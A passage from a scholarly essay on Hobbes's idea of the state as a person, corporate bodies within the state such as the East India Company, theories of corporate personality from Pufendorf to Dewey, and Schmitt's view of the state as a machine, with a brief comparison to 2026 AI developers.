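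Olsthoorn (2021), in *Leviathan Inc.*, avoids the problem by separating two steps. The sovereign first represents each subject individually. This representation is not fictional, because each subject has authorised him, and it turns the multitude into one body. The sovereign then also represents that body, but by fiction, because the body did not authorise him. In the settlers' case, ten real grants of authority make the ten settlers a corporation, and the governor then speaks for the corporation.

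Olsthoorn's best evidence is Hobbes's requirement that a multitude becomes one person only "with the consent of every one of that multitude in particular". He can also appeal to chapter 17, where Hobbes called the result "a reall Unitie of them all". But in the English *Leviathan* the sovereign bears only one person, that of the commonwealth, and Olsthoorn has to treat this as a mistake that Hobbes corrected in 1668. He advises readers to look in Hobbes's other texts for his theory of the state, even though *Leviathan* made that theory famous. His reading also brings back the medieval lawyers' problem of replacement. If the state is an incorporation of the people who authorised the sovereign, each newcomer has to authorise him too, and a child born in the settlement has not done so.

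Another interpretation treats the state as closely analogous to a natural person. Hobbes wrote that to personate is to represent "himself or another", so even a man who speaks for himself is a kind of representative. On this view, a person is always a relation between a speaker and those whose words he speaks, and the state is a set of these relations between the sovereign and each subject, with no further person in between. This fits Hobbes's description of the sovereign as "the absolute Representative of all the subjects".

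This interpretation would limit the sovereign, who could do in a subject's name only what the subject could rightly have done in his own. According to its defenders, Hobbes thought that even outside the state a man has no right to act from cruelty or pride, and may do only what he could sincerely think necessary to preserve himself. A king who refused a safe offer of peace, or punished people without first finding them guilty, would then no longer be acting for his subjects. But Hobbes also wrote in chapter 14 that in the state of nature every man has a right to every thing, even to one another's body. If each subject starts with so wide a right, a sovereign could do almost anything on his behalf.

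### The character and the actor

Fleming's comparison of the state to a character in a play comes from his reading of Hobbes. In *The two faces of personhood*, he argues that Hobbes used "person" both for representatives, such as an estate agent, and for those they represent, such as the agent's client. He concludes that the sovereign is the actor, or representative, and that the state is a person only in the sense of being represented. He agrees with Runciman that the state is a person by fiction, but in his *Reply to Critics* he finds Runciman inconsistent for saying both that all persons are representatives and that the state, which represents nobody, is a person.

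Fleming's main evidence is Hobbes's statement that a commonwealth "hath no Will" except the will of whoever holds sovereign power. But Hobbes also called the civil law "the Will and Appetite of the State", and in the Introduction he gave the artificial man a memory, a reason and a will. Fleming accepts that Hobbes gave the state a will, but denies that it can differ from the sovereign's. He thinks Hobbes had a political reason to rule that out. If the state had a will of its own, subjects could accuse the sovereign of misrepresenting it.

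In *Rilla on Leviathan on a Leash (3)*, Rilla objects to Fleming's claim that Hobbes "decouples personhood from metaphysical conceptions of agency". He argues that a sovereign can represent the state well or badly, and that this makes sense only if the state has a will to which the sovereign should conform. Hobbes wrote that if a sovereign grants a liberty that would undermine his own authority, people should understand that this was not his will. Fleming replies that an actor can play Robin Hood well or badly even though Robin Hood wants nothing, because the audience judges whether the performance is plausible. He also asks those who think the state is an actor to say what character it plays. If it plays the people, it would be playing itself, because Hobbes held that the people and the state are the same thing.

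Fleming's is the better reading of Hobbes in this exchange, although Rilla's example shows that Hobbes could tell a ruler's considered will from his passing one. Martell goes further than Fleming, arguing that Hobbes's theory of voluntary action rules out group agents of any kind. Hobbes defined the will as the last appetite before an action, and a group has no appetites apart from those of its members. Once a group has an authorised representative, its members acquire duties, and by carrying them out they make the group look like an agent. Fleming comes a little closer to treating assemblies as agents, calling them fictional actors.

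Whether a state is a character or an agent matters when the people in it change. Hamlet survives a change of cast, but nothing in Hamlet can make up for a bad actor. Similarly, Fleming holds that a multitude remains one person as long as it has an unbroken series of authorised representatives. He argues that Poland and Ethiopia continued to exist while other countries occupied all their territory, because their representatives continued to speak in their names. In such a case the state keeps its identity, debts and treaties, but whether it is prudent or cruel depends entirely on whoever represents it next.

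If a state were an agent, with goals and judgements of its own built into its laws, records and procedures, these could outlast a foolish king and perhaps restrain him. Hobbes's artificial man has some of the parts this would require, with counsellors serving as its memory and laws as its reason. But in *Leviathan* the laws are the sovereign's commands and the counsellors only advise him, so neither can restrain him.

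The theatrical comparison also cannot settle who should represent the state. After 1649 both the House of Commons and the dead king's eldest son claimed to speak for England, and the state could not choose between them because it can act only through a representative. Hobbes answered that subjects owe a sovereign obedience for as long as he can protect them, and no longer. By early 1652 he was back in London, living under the republic.

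## Hobbes's warning about corporations inside the state

London, where Hobbes settled on his return, had done more than any other place to defeat the king he supported. The city was a corporation with its own courts, treasury and militia. England had many smaller corporations, including towns, universities and companies of merchants. Hobbes's account of how a multitude becomes one person fitted all of them, since each had a man or an assembly to speak for its members. He therefore had to explain why they were not commonwealths themselves.

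### Bodies with a licence

In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes the commonwealth, which is subject to nobody but its own representative, from the "bodies politic" that a sovereign sets up inside it. The representative of such a body always has limited power, because unlimited power would make him a second sovereign. The sovereign sets these limits in letters, a sealed charter that the representative can show to anyone, and ordinary law limits him in matters the letters don't cover.

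If a single representative exceeds the authority his letters give him, the act is his alone. If an assembly does so, Hobbes attributes the act to the assembly and to those who voted for it, but not to members who voted against it or stayed away. The sovereign cannot flog or hang an assembly, but can fine it, if it has common funds in which the innocent members own no share, or dissolve it, which Hobbes calls a "capital" penalty for such bodies.

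Debts follow a similar rule. Suppose a town council of ten borrows £1,000 from an outsider, with six members in favour, three against and one absent. Each of the six owes the whole £1,000 until one of them pays it, and the other four owe nothing. If the lender sits on the council, he can claim only from the common chest. Hobbes advises members who disagree with a decision to have their dissent recorded. Members of a sovereign assembly may not do this, because a protest there would deny its sovereignty.

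Hobbes changed the rule for companies of merchants, making every member liable to an outsider for the whole debt, however he had voted. He reasoned that an outsider cannot know the company's private rules. He did not explain why the same ignorance should not also make councillors who voted no liable. He had moved far from Ulpian, who held that members do not owe what their corporation owes.

In Hobbes's account, a company may sue a member who owes it money, but it may not seize his goods or imprison him on its own authority. That would make it the judge in its own case, which Hobbes allowed only to a sovereign.

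### The double monopoly

Hobbes had first-hand experience of trading companies. *The State of the Company* (Hein Jessen, 2012) describes how Hobbes attended many meetings of the Virginia Company between 1622 and 1624, as a shareholder and as an employee of Lord Cavendish, one of its leading members. He helped to draft documents and saw quarrels in which some powerful members opposed the king. He also saw the company end in 1624, when a royal court took away its charter.

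Hobbes argued that merchants want a charter because it makes them the only buyers and the only sellers, since an ordinary partnership is enough to share the cost of a ship. If only one company may trade with Turkey, an English weaver who makes cloth for the Turkish market has one possible buyer, and an English grocer who wants Turkish currants has one possible supplier. In Turkey, the company is the only seller of English cloth and the only English buyer of currants. It can therefore buy at lower prices and sell at higher ones in both countries.

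Hobbes called this a double monopoly, with one part harming people at home and the other harming foreigners. He objected only to the harm at home. He thought such companies would be very profitable for a commonwealth if their members acted as one body abroad but competed with each other in England.

### Worms in the entrails

Chapter 29 of Leviathan lists the diseases that can kill a commonwealth. One is a town so large that it can raise and pay for a great army by itself. Hobbes also includes the great number of corporations, which he says are like "many lesser Commonwealths in the bowels of a greater" and compares to worms in a man's entrails.

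Hein Jessen thinks Hobbes's warning was aimed mainly at London. The city's merchants lent Parliament money, and in November 1642 its part-time soldiers helped turn back the king's army a few miles to the west. In *Behemoth*, his later history of the civil war, Hobbes wrote that London and other trading towns had admired the prosperity of the Dutch after their revolt against the king of Spain, and expected a change of government to bring them the same.

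Hobbes's comparison of corporations to worms fits poorly with chapter 22, where lawful corporations are the muscles of the commonwealth and only unlawful ones are boils and tumours. London's corporation was lawful. But unlike a muscle, which moves as the rest of the body directs, a worm has a life of its own. Hobbes seems to have feared that a lawful corporation could become able to manage without the state that licensed it.

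It is less clear that Hobbes had trading companies in mind. The English word "corporations" covers them, but in the Latin edition he wrote of incorporated towns. He compared the concentration of private wealth to a separate disease, pleurisy, which he blamed on blood collecting in the wrong place. In a state, the equivalent is too much treasure gathering in a few private hands, through monopolies or contracts to collect the public revenue.

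Hobbes describes other dangers in the two chapters. A subject may keep more servants than his estate requires, or private men may judge good and evil for themselves instead of by the law. A church may give people a second master, or an army may follow a popular general, as Caesar's did. Force, revenue, independent judgement and a separate allegiance recur as marks of a rival commonwealth, though Hobbes did not list them together.

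### Whose acts are a company's acts?

Hobbes's readers disagree about whether the companies he described get their authority from the state or from elsewhere. The difference matters because a company that gets its authority from the state should be easier to control. Claassen (2021), in *Hobbes Meets the Modern Business Corporation*, traces a company's authority to the state. Subjects authorise the sovereign, and the sovereign authorises the company through its letters, so every subject is an author of what the company lawfully does. The company's merchants may still pursue their own profit, but within a public framework, and Hobbes's complaint about monopoly shows when that profit comes at the public's expense.

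Fleming likewise treats Hobbes's corporations as extensions of the state. Kubala (2023) agrees in *Hobbes, ius gentium, and the corporation*, though his main subject is resistance to rulers. He argues that Hobbes incorporated the state and not the people, which left the people with no corporate standing from which to oppose their sovereign.

In *Who Speaks for the Corporation?*, Mansell (2025) replies that the shareholders are the authors. On his reading, the sovereign's letters permit a company to exist and limit its representative's power, but the merchants themselves appoint the representative when they "bind themselves up in one corporation", as Hobbes puts it.

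Claassen and Mansell both appeal to the passage where Hobbes says that whatever a representative does within his letters "is the act of every one". Claassen takes this to mean every subject. Mansell points out that the Latin edition adds words restricting it to the members of the body, which is good evidence about whom Hobbes meant. But Hobbes says the members are authors because they authorised the sovereign who issued the letters, and everyone else in the country had authorised him too. Claassen therefore has the better argument about lawful acts, while Mansell has the better argument about debts and fines, because Hobbes held the merchants liable for those and never the public.

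The difference would matter to the inhabitants of a foreign port that a company's ships had burned. If the company's letters allowed it to make war, then on Claassen's reading England burned the port, and the inhabitants should seek compensation from the English state. On Mansell's reading, they should seek it from the shareholders, including any who bought their shares after the attack. If the letters did not allow war, then on both readings whoever voted for the attack or carried it out is to blame.

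Mansell separates blame from the duty to pay. His example is BP, which paid an estimated $61.6 billion between 2010 and 2016 over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The money came out of the company, so the cost also fell on people who bought shares after the spill and had done nothing wrong. Hobbes would have let an unpaid supplier pursue any one of a company's merchants for its whole debt, but a modern shareholder can lose no more than he paid for his shares.

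### The East India Company

According to Hein Jessen, charters of the period allowed trading companies to make war and peace with non-Christians, pass laws and judge cases under them, build forts and sometimes coin money. The English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600, eventually used such powers to govern much of India.

Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Robert Clive, its governor in Bengal, told the directors to expect about 25 million rupees a year. From this he subtracted 6 million for the Company's civil and military expenses, 4.2 million for the local ruler's allowance and 2.6 million in tribute to the emperor:

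25 − 6 − 4.2 − 2.6 = 12.2 million rupees,

or about £1.65 million, as clear profit. The Company's army grew from roughly 18,000 men in 1763 to about 150,000 in 1805, most of them Indian. By the 1850s it was collecting around £30 million a year.

Clive's forecast was too optimistic. A terrible famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, while the Company kept demanding its taxes. In 1772 the Company had to ask the British government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to take control of the Company.

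| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general and council for Bengal, and made the Company show ministers its correspondence about Indian government and revenue |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control to direct the Company's civil, military and tax business |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants, but left the Company its monopoly of trade with China |
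| 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and the Company's remaining trade, and left it to govern India in trust for the Crown |
| 1858 | Transferred India's government and the Company's army to the Crown, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 |
| 1873 | Dissolved the Company, with effect from 1 June 1874 |

Much of this fits Hobbes's warning. The Company had all four marks, and he would have recognised the remedy, since the sovereign first narrowed its letters and then withdrew them. The Company resisted with votes and petitions, and in 1783 its supporters helped to bring down a government that wanted to hand its affairs to commissioners chosen by Parliament. But unlike London, which had turned its soldiers on the king, the Company never turned its army on Britain. The nearest thing to a revolt came in 1859, when thousands of its European soldiers protested that they had enlisted with the Company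 and were being made to serve the queen without being asked. The government let about ten thousand of them go home.

The comparison with worms fits less well, because worms weaken the body they live in. The Company brought Britain trade and territory, and in 1767 it agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. When the state took over from the Company, it kept the army, the taxes and most of the officials, and ruled India for another 89 years. Hobbes's list of diseases also includes conquests that a state never unites with itself, which he likened to tumours and thought often safer to lose than to keep, and an "insatiable appetite" for enlarging dominion. By his standards, Parliament removed a powerful corporation from inside the state but gave the state another disease by keeping the Company's conquests.

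Indian taxpayers, rather than either party in the modern dispute, paid the East India Company's dividends and debts. In 1833 Parliament guaranteed the shareholders 10.5% a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, out of Indian revenue, and in 1858 it charged the Company's debts to India alone. Indian taxpayers had neither bought shares nor voted for Parliament. Hobbes could answer that they had authorised their conquerors by submitting to them, but that would make them liable for the costs of their own conquest.

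### AI developers in 2026

The largest AI developers share some of these features, though none is close to being an East India Company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November, more than most governments collect in taxes. But that money comes from customers, who can go elsewhere. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone can download was only about three months behind the best that companies sell access to. Hobbes blamed the disease he compared to pleurisy on monopolies and contracts to collect taxes, and so far the developers have neither.

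AI companies also have no soldiers, whereas the East India Company had its own army, though a director might have waited six months for news of a battle. Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reportedly ran inside Maven, a system that the American military used to select targets in its war on Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026).

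AI developers most resemble a rival commonwealth in the judgements they have to make. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. They had told the American government first, and they are keeping the methods secret. Hobbes would want a subject to behave this way, but two companies still had to decide what to do with knowledge that an enemy state would badly want.

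Hobbes was suspicious of leagues between subjects because they can get their rights from the sovereign and don't need private alliances. Agreements between rivals are similarly suspect under American competition law. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI developers, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow talks about safety. This resembles a request for what Hobbes called letters, the sovereign's written authorization for a group of subjects to act together.

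Hobbes held that leagues between commonwealths were lawful because no higher power keeps the peace between them. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is neither a league of commonwealths nor a league of subjects, because both states and companies signed it. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

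Hobbes held that only someone with the sovereign's authority can represent a commonwealth abroad. The American companies therefore signed on their own behalf, and can keep their promises only as far as American law allows. Their signatures suggest that six governments valued the companies' own promises on public safety, but signing beside a government does not make a company a lesser commonwealth.

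The people who work for these companies or use their products owe them no separate allegiance. They obey the law of the country they live in, and can resign or cancel a subscription. Whether the models have a separate allegiance is harder to say. Anthropic has written a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found that training older Claude models on documents about this constitution made them behave better. Hobbes classed those who teach people their duty to the sovereign as public ministers, who should teach only by the sovereign's authority. If a ministry replaced its clerks with Claude, a private company would have taught the new clerks their duties.

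## From Pufendorf to Maitland: whether corporate persons are real

Hobbes held that the state had no will except its sovereign's. Within about a century, other writers had argued that the state's will could differ from its ruler's, and then that it could differ from what any of its citizens privately wanted. Nineteenth-century lawyers asked whether companies, churches and trade unions had wills as well.

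### How the state acquired a will

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, in *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), adopted much of Hobbes's theory but called the state a compound moral person. A moral person is one or more human beings considered in a social role, such as a judge or a senate, so "moral" here has little to do with goodness. A moral person is compound if it is made up of several people. Pufendorf discussed fictitious persons under a separate heading and did not include the state among them.

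Pufendorf also changed Hobbes's founding agreement, in which the governor promises nothing. In Pufendorf's version, people first agree to become fellow citizens, then choose a form of government, and finally make a second agreement with the governor, who promises to look after their safety in return for their obedience. They are therefore a community of some kind before they have a governor, and the governor can break his promise to them.

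Pufendorf modelled the state's decisions on those of a human being. He thought a free choice begins in the understanding, which compares the options, and ends in the will, which picks one. Holland explains in *Samuel Pufendorf on Multiple Monarchy and Composite Kingdoms* how Pufendorf divided these faculties among the parts of a state. An absolute king supplies both. If the people have made the king promise to get a council's consent to new taxes, the council serves as the state's understanding on that subject and the king supplies only the will. If the king then orders a tax that the council has refused, Pufendorf thought he was merely expressing a private wish and the state had ordered nothing. Hobbes would have said that a king who needs such consent is not sovereign.

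Skinner treats Pufendorf as Hobbes's follower because Pufendorf's state still needs a representative before it can act. Fleming told Wessels that theorists who regard states as agents are heirs to Pufendorf and not to Hobbes. Skinner is right that Pufendorf's state wills nothing until a king or a majority wills it. But once a constitution can stop a king's order from counting as the state's, the state's will is no longer simply whatever its ruler wants. Hobbes had refused to allow this. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel went a little further in 1758, when he defined the state as a moral person with an understanding and a will "peculiar to itself".

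In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that the people become one body by agreeing to unite, and that they cannot hand the will of that body, which he called the general will, to a king or a parliament. The government only carries out their laws. Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the "will of all", which is a sum of private wishes. For example, if a hundred families share a pasture that can feed two hundred cows, each family would most like to graze five cows while its neighbours keep to two, but the general will is a limit of two cows each. A family that breaks the limit is acting against a will it shares as a member, so the others may make it comply, which Rousseau notoriously described as forcing it to be free.

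Rousseau wanted citizens to vote for what would be good for everyone. But a vote count doesn't show whether the majority was public-spirited or selfish, so it is hard to know when the result matches the general will. He also feared that members of a faction would vote for its interest, so he wanted no associations between the citizen and the state. In 1791 the French revolutionaries banned associations of workers or employers in the same trade.

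### Four theories of the corporation

Such bans did not last. By the mid-nineteenth century, joint-stock companies were building railways across Europe, and lawyers needed to know what kind of thing a company was. They had four main answers.

The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny revived the medieval idea of the *persona ficta*. He held that a corporation can own property but cannot know, intend or do anything. Its officers are like the guardians of a small child in Roman law. They can acquire property for it and make contracts that bind it, but they cannot make it guilty of a wrong. Savigny's view explains how a college can own land even when it has no members left. Critics complained that it turned corporations into helpless wards whose guardians the state had to appoint. The comparison fits a joint-stock company badly because, unlike a child, the company exists because the people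 acting as its guardians wanted to make money.

Savigny also thought a corporation needed the state's authority to exist, so people often confuse his theory with the concession theory. The American philosopher John Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, distinguished the two. The fiction theory is about what a corporation is, while the concession theory holds that a corporation's legal powers come from the state, whatever a corporation is. Chief Justice John Marshall's judgment in the Dartmouth College case of 1819 contains both ideas, since he called a corporation an artificial being and the "mere creature of law".

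Limited liability is a good argument for the concession theory. Two carriers can agree to share their losses, but their agreement cannot restrict a stranger whom their cart runs over to claiming from the firm's funds. Only the law can take away the stranger's right to claim from the carriers' own property. But many groups act together without anyone's permission. English workers organised strikes when the law still treated their unions as conspiracies, which is hard to explain if a union is nothing until the state recognises it. A defender of the theory can answer that the state grants only legal powers, but then he has to admit that something already existed to receive them.

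On the aggregate theory, a company is just its members. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, a chapter on whether AI systems could be legal persons, describes the company's name on this view as shorthand for a web of private arrangements. The theory assumes no mysterious extra entity, and it is a useful reminder that people bear the cost when a company pays. But it cannot easily explain how a company can owe money to someone who holds almost all its shares, since he would then owe nearly all of the debt to himself. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares, and the company still owed him £10,000 of the price when it failed. In 1897 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he could claim this money ahead of the ordinary creditors and owed them nothing himself.

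Otto von Gierke, a German legal historian, held that a corporation is a real person with a will of its own, which the law recognizes rather than creates. His English admirers often quoted the jurist A. V. Dicey, who wrote that people who bind themselves together for a common purpose create a body that differs from its members "by the very nature of things". Dewey accepted this but did not see why such a body should be a person. The family is a difficult case for Gierke's followers. Few groups are more closely united in feeling and purpose, yet the law does not treat a family as a person, even though it grants that status to a company with a registered address and no staff.

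### A fraud at the weighbridge

Suppose three clerks at a coal company tamper with the scales, hoping that better sales will get them promoted. Customers pay the company £5,000 for coal they never receive. A laundry that runs short of fuel loses another £3,000 in business. No director ordered the fraud or knew of it. The clerks are liable under every theory, but they probably can't pay the £8,000.

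| Theory | Who else is liable |
|---|---|
| Fiction | The company, but only for the £5,000 it gained |
| Concession | Whoever the company's charter or the general law makes liable |
| Aggregate | The shareholders, as the clerks' employers, for £8,000 unless a statute limits what they owe |
| Real entity | The company, for £8,000 and possibly a fine, if the fraud was its own act |

Savigny's answer is close to the one Ulpian gave about towns, and under it the laundry would have to get its £3,000 from the clerks. Under the concession theory, a legislature could make the company pay the full amount as a condition of doing business or exempt it entirely, so the company's liability depends on the law in force.

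The other two answers are less secure than they look in the table. If a company is only its members, a shareholder who bought his shares last week can object that he never employed the clerks, and it is not obvious why he should pay for what other members' employees did. Gierke distinguished a corporation's organs, through which it acts itself, from its ordinary employees. The directors are an organ, but a weighbridge clerk probably isn't. A follower of Gierke would therefore have to trace the fraud to the company in some other way, for instance by showing that the directors had set sales targets nobody could meet honestly. Current theorists of group agency also look for faults of this kind, which belong more to an organisation's procedures than to any one person in it.

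English judges did not need these theories to hold a corporation liable. In 1867 they held a bank liable for a fraud its manager had committed in the course of his work and for the bank's benefit, although nobody had told him to commit it. They applied the same rule to the bank as to any other employer. The coal company's customers could have relied on that case, whichever theory the judge preferred.

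### Groups against the state

Gierke did not want to weaken the state. His practical dispute was with Savigny's followers, over the civil code Germany was then drafting, and Dewey remarks that no influential German writer of the time would have belittled the state's personality. Maitland, who published an English translation of part of Gierke's work in 1900, saw that the argument could go further. If a town or a church has a real will of its own, the state did not create it by granting a charter. Maitland also warned that the state's claim to a real will is "insecure" if no other group may have one, because any reason to call a town's will a fiction also applies to the state's.

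Maitland found good examples in England, where chapels and clubs had lasted for generations without asking the state to make them legal persons. Trustees held their property for the members' benefit.

A lawsuit made the question urgent for John Neville Figgis, an Anglican priest and historian. In 1900 the great majority of the Free Church of Scotland voted to unite with another church. A minority with fewer than thirty ministers refused, and claimed all the old church's property. In 1904 the House of Lords awarded it to them, reasoning that donors had given the money to support particular doctrines, which the majority had abandoned. Figgis thought that a church was a living body that could change its doctrines, and that the judges had treated it as a fund tied forever to its founders' wishes. Parliament had to divide the property the next year because the minority could not run it all.

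Harold Laski, a young political theorist on the left, applied the argument to every kind of association. In a 1916 essay he recalled Hobbes's comparison of corporations to worms, and blamed this way of thinking for a state that tolerated no rivals. He saw groups everywhere that challenged the state's supremacy and would not be absorbed into it. He had recent evidence from South Wales, where some 200,000 miners had gone on strike in July 1915, in wartime and in defiance of a new law, and the government had given way to most of their demands.

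Figgis, Laski and their allies became known as the pluralists. Their critics replied that a state which is only one group among many cannot settle conflicts between the others. If a union expels a member and his employer then has to dismiss him, the union may appeal to its right to govern itself and the man to his right to earn a living. Someone has to decide between them, and a judge who represents only another association has no better claim to obedience than the union. Figgis partly conceded this, since he thought of the state as a society of societies that had to keep the others within bounds.

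The critics were right that there must be a last court of appeal, at least for disputes that the parties cannot settle themselves. But a state can judge disputes between groups without having created those groups. The pluralists could therefore accept the court and still deny that the union exists by the state's permission, or that the state may dissolve it at will. They had more trouble explaining what should happen when a group as strong as the miners ignores the court.

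Dewey had a different objection to Laski's argument. He accepted that groups resist the state, but said this shows they have wills like a person's only if one already assumes that the state has such a will. He thought theorists had first attributed personality to the state because national states were growing more powerful, and were now attributing it to unions and churches because those had become powerful too.

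### Dewey and the railway union

Dewey proposed that in law "person" should mean only something that has rights and duties. He thought it as pointless to object that a company has no mind as to object that a dry wine is wet. His test was whether giving something rights and duties changes what it does. Companies behave differently when they can be sued, but a tree would grow the same way with or without rights and duties.

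Dewey's test is less neutral than it seems. New Zealand has since made a river a legal person, as Chesterman notes, and this did not change how the river behaves. Dewey could reply that the people who speak for the river now behave differently, but that would make the river a person through its representatives, as Hobbes's bridge was.

His historical argument does not depend on the test. He claimed that each theory had served opposite political ends, and he had good examples. The French jurist Léon Duguit denied that the state is a person and the English political theorist Ernest Barker insisted that it is one, yet both wanted courts to hold the state liable for what its officials did. American judges called corporations artificial and still gave them constitutional protections written for people, though the historians Lamoreaux and Novak stress that corporations never received all the rights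 of a human being. Marshall called the corporation a mere creature of law in a judgment that protected Dartmouth College against a state legislature's attempt to take it over.

Dewey mentions, without discussing them, two cases that the House of Lords decided against the same trade union, the Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants. They make a good test of his claim. In 1900 the union backed a strike on the Taff Vale Railway in South Wales, and the company sued it for the damage. The union's lawyers argued that it was neither a human being nor a corporation, so nobody could sue it by name. In 1901 the Lords ruled that the company could, and the union paid about £42,000 in damages and costs. But the Lords disagreed about what the company was suing. Lord Brampton thought that by registering, the union had become a legal entity distinct from its members, while Lord Lindley thought its name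 was only a convenient way of suing the members together.

Walter Osborne, a railway porter and a Liberal, brought the other case because he objected to the union spending his subscriptions on Labour members of Parliament. In December 1909 the Lords ruled in his favour. Most of them reasoned that Parliament had defined the purposes of trade unions in two Acts of the 1870s, and that paying politicians was not among those purposes. The law therefore treated the union as a person that could be held liable for a strike, without letting it choose its own purposes.

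The Taff Vale judgments support Dewey strongly, since two judges with opposite views of the union reached the same result. But Taff Vale and Osborne together suggest a limit to his argument. Anyone who consistently believed that unions were real persons should have welcomed the Taff Vale decision and condemned the Osborne one, because a real person pays for the harm it does and decides how to spend its own money. Gierke's theory therefore had consequences for the law, but they suited neither side, since employers welcomed both rulings and the union wanted both undone. Parliament gave the union most of what it wanted. In 1906 it protected the union's funds from such lawsuits, and in 1913 it allowed the union to spend money on politics from a separate fund to which any member could refuse to contribute.

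## Schmitt in the 1930s: the state as a neutral machine

Laski welcomed unions and churches that the state could not absorb. The German jurist Carl Schmitt also read the pluralists, but he thought such groups were dismantling the state. Political gangs were fighting in German streets in the early 1930s, and Schmitt wanted a state strong enough to stand above every party. In May 1933 he joined the Nazi party. He held official posts under the regime and defended it in print, sometimes in antisemitic terms, until an SS newspaper attacked him in 1936. He kept his chair at the University of Berlin and published his two studies of Hobbes's state over the next two years.

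Scholars disagree about how far Schmitt's earlier work pointed towards Nazism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* cites several who deny that he was defending a liberal order before 1933 and stress how much his ideas of law and sovereignty shared with fascism.

### The search for neutral ground

Schmitt had worked out part of his argument in an October 1929 lecture in Barcelona, *Das Zeitalter der Neutralisierungen und Entpolitisierungen* ("The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations", translated in the 2007 edition of his *The Concept of the Political*). He described four centuries in which Europe's leading thinkers kept changing the subject to escape a quarrel, but found a new one each time. In the sixteenth century they argued about theology, and people killed each other over it. In the seventeenth they turned to metaphysics and natural science, hoping to find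 questions on which members of any church could agree. They moved on to morality in the eighteenth century and to economics in the nineteenth.

By 1929 many people expected technology to end the series. They thought people of any nation or class could accept the solution to a technical problem, just as the post office delivers a parcel whatever is inside it. Schmitt replied that technology is always an instrument and a weapon, and that "precisely because it serves all, it is not neutral". Printing had led to freedom of the press, but in his day a monopoly controlled radio and censors controlled film. An engineer can work out how to reach every home by radio, but the transmitter's design doesn't determine who may speak on it.

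In the 1930s Schmitt came to think that the state was a neutral tool, one that anyone can use for any purpose, and therefore not neutral ground, where rivals can meet without fighting. Because a radio transmitter is a neutral tool, for example, whoever seizes it can use it against everyone else, so it is not neutral ground.

### How the sovereign became a part

In 1937 Schmitt published an essay on the state as a mechanism in Hobbes and Descartes. Descartes had described the human body as a machine with a soul. Schmitt thought that Hobbes applied this description to the state, with the sovereign as its soul. In this reading, the state became a manufactured product, like a clock, that people had designed to protect their lives. It had no other place in nature or in God's plan.

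Schmitt argued that the sovereign, the soul of Hobbes's state, also became part of the machine, because people had made him for the same purpose as the rest. The British monarchy illustrates this, though the example is not Schmitt's. A bill becomes law only when the monarch assents to it, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Assent is now a procedural step that ministers can count on.

Schmitt's 1938 book on Hobbes's *Leviathan* presented this argument as a history. McCormick (1994) explains in *Fear, Technology, and the State* that Schmitt found three Leviathans in Hobbes: a mythical monster, a representative person and a machine. The monster and the person could keep people in awe, but over the following centuries the machine displaced both.

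Schmitt thought lawyers had come to judge the state as people judge a machine, by whether it works, and no longer as they might judge a king, by whether he is just or has a right to the throne. On this view, a law was valid if the state had issued it as a command, whatever its content. Such a state could tolerate dissenters or persecute them and still be neutral in Schmitt's sense, because, as he put it, "the state machine either functions or does not function". A machine of this kind isn't tied to any one purpose, so whoever controls it can use it for his own. Schmitt noted that liberals and communists, who agreed on little else, both regarded the state as such a machine.

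### The crack in Leviathan

Schmitt used Hobbes's discussion of miracles to explain how others came to control the machine. Hobbes let the sovereign decide whether subjects must publicly accept an event as a miracle, but left each subject free to believe in it or not. Schmitt called this exception a "barely visible crack". He thought people who were free to judge miracles in private would eventually judge everything else in private too, and would obey the state without loyalty. They would instead be loyal to churches, societies and later political parties, which would in time return to public life and take over the state's machinery.

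Schmitt complained that such groups ruled without answering for what they did. Suppose an employers' federation drafts a law that ruins a region's farmers, and a friendly party passes it. When the farmers riot, the police have to face them and the treasury has to compensate them. The party may lose an election, but the federation can say it is a private body and has never governed anyone. Schmitt had made a similar complaint about economic power in *The Concept of the Political*. He thought such power was deceptive when it passed for unpolitical and so escaped responsibility.

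Hobbes had worried about corporations rich and strong enough to do without the state, whereas Schmitt feared groups that needed no army or treasury of their own because they could use the state's.

The Nazi party fits this description well. When the president appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, Hitler took over ministries, police forces and tax offices that were already working. McCormick suggests that the 1938 book may covertly describe National Socialism as one faction bringing the lawlessness of the state of nature to the efficient machinery of a modern state. If so, Schmitt was describing something he had helped to build. Schmitt had wanted the Weimar president to act as a neutral force above the parties. The jurist Hans Kelsen asked what would prevent the president from taking sides, and McCormick finds no answer in Schmitt's work, either then or in 1938.

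### What Schmitt blamed on Jews

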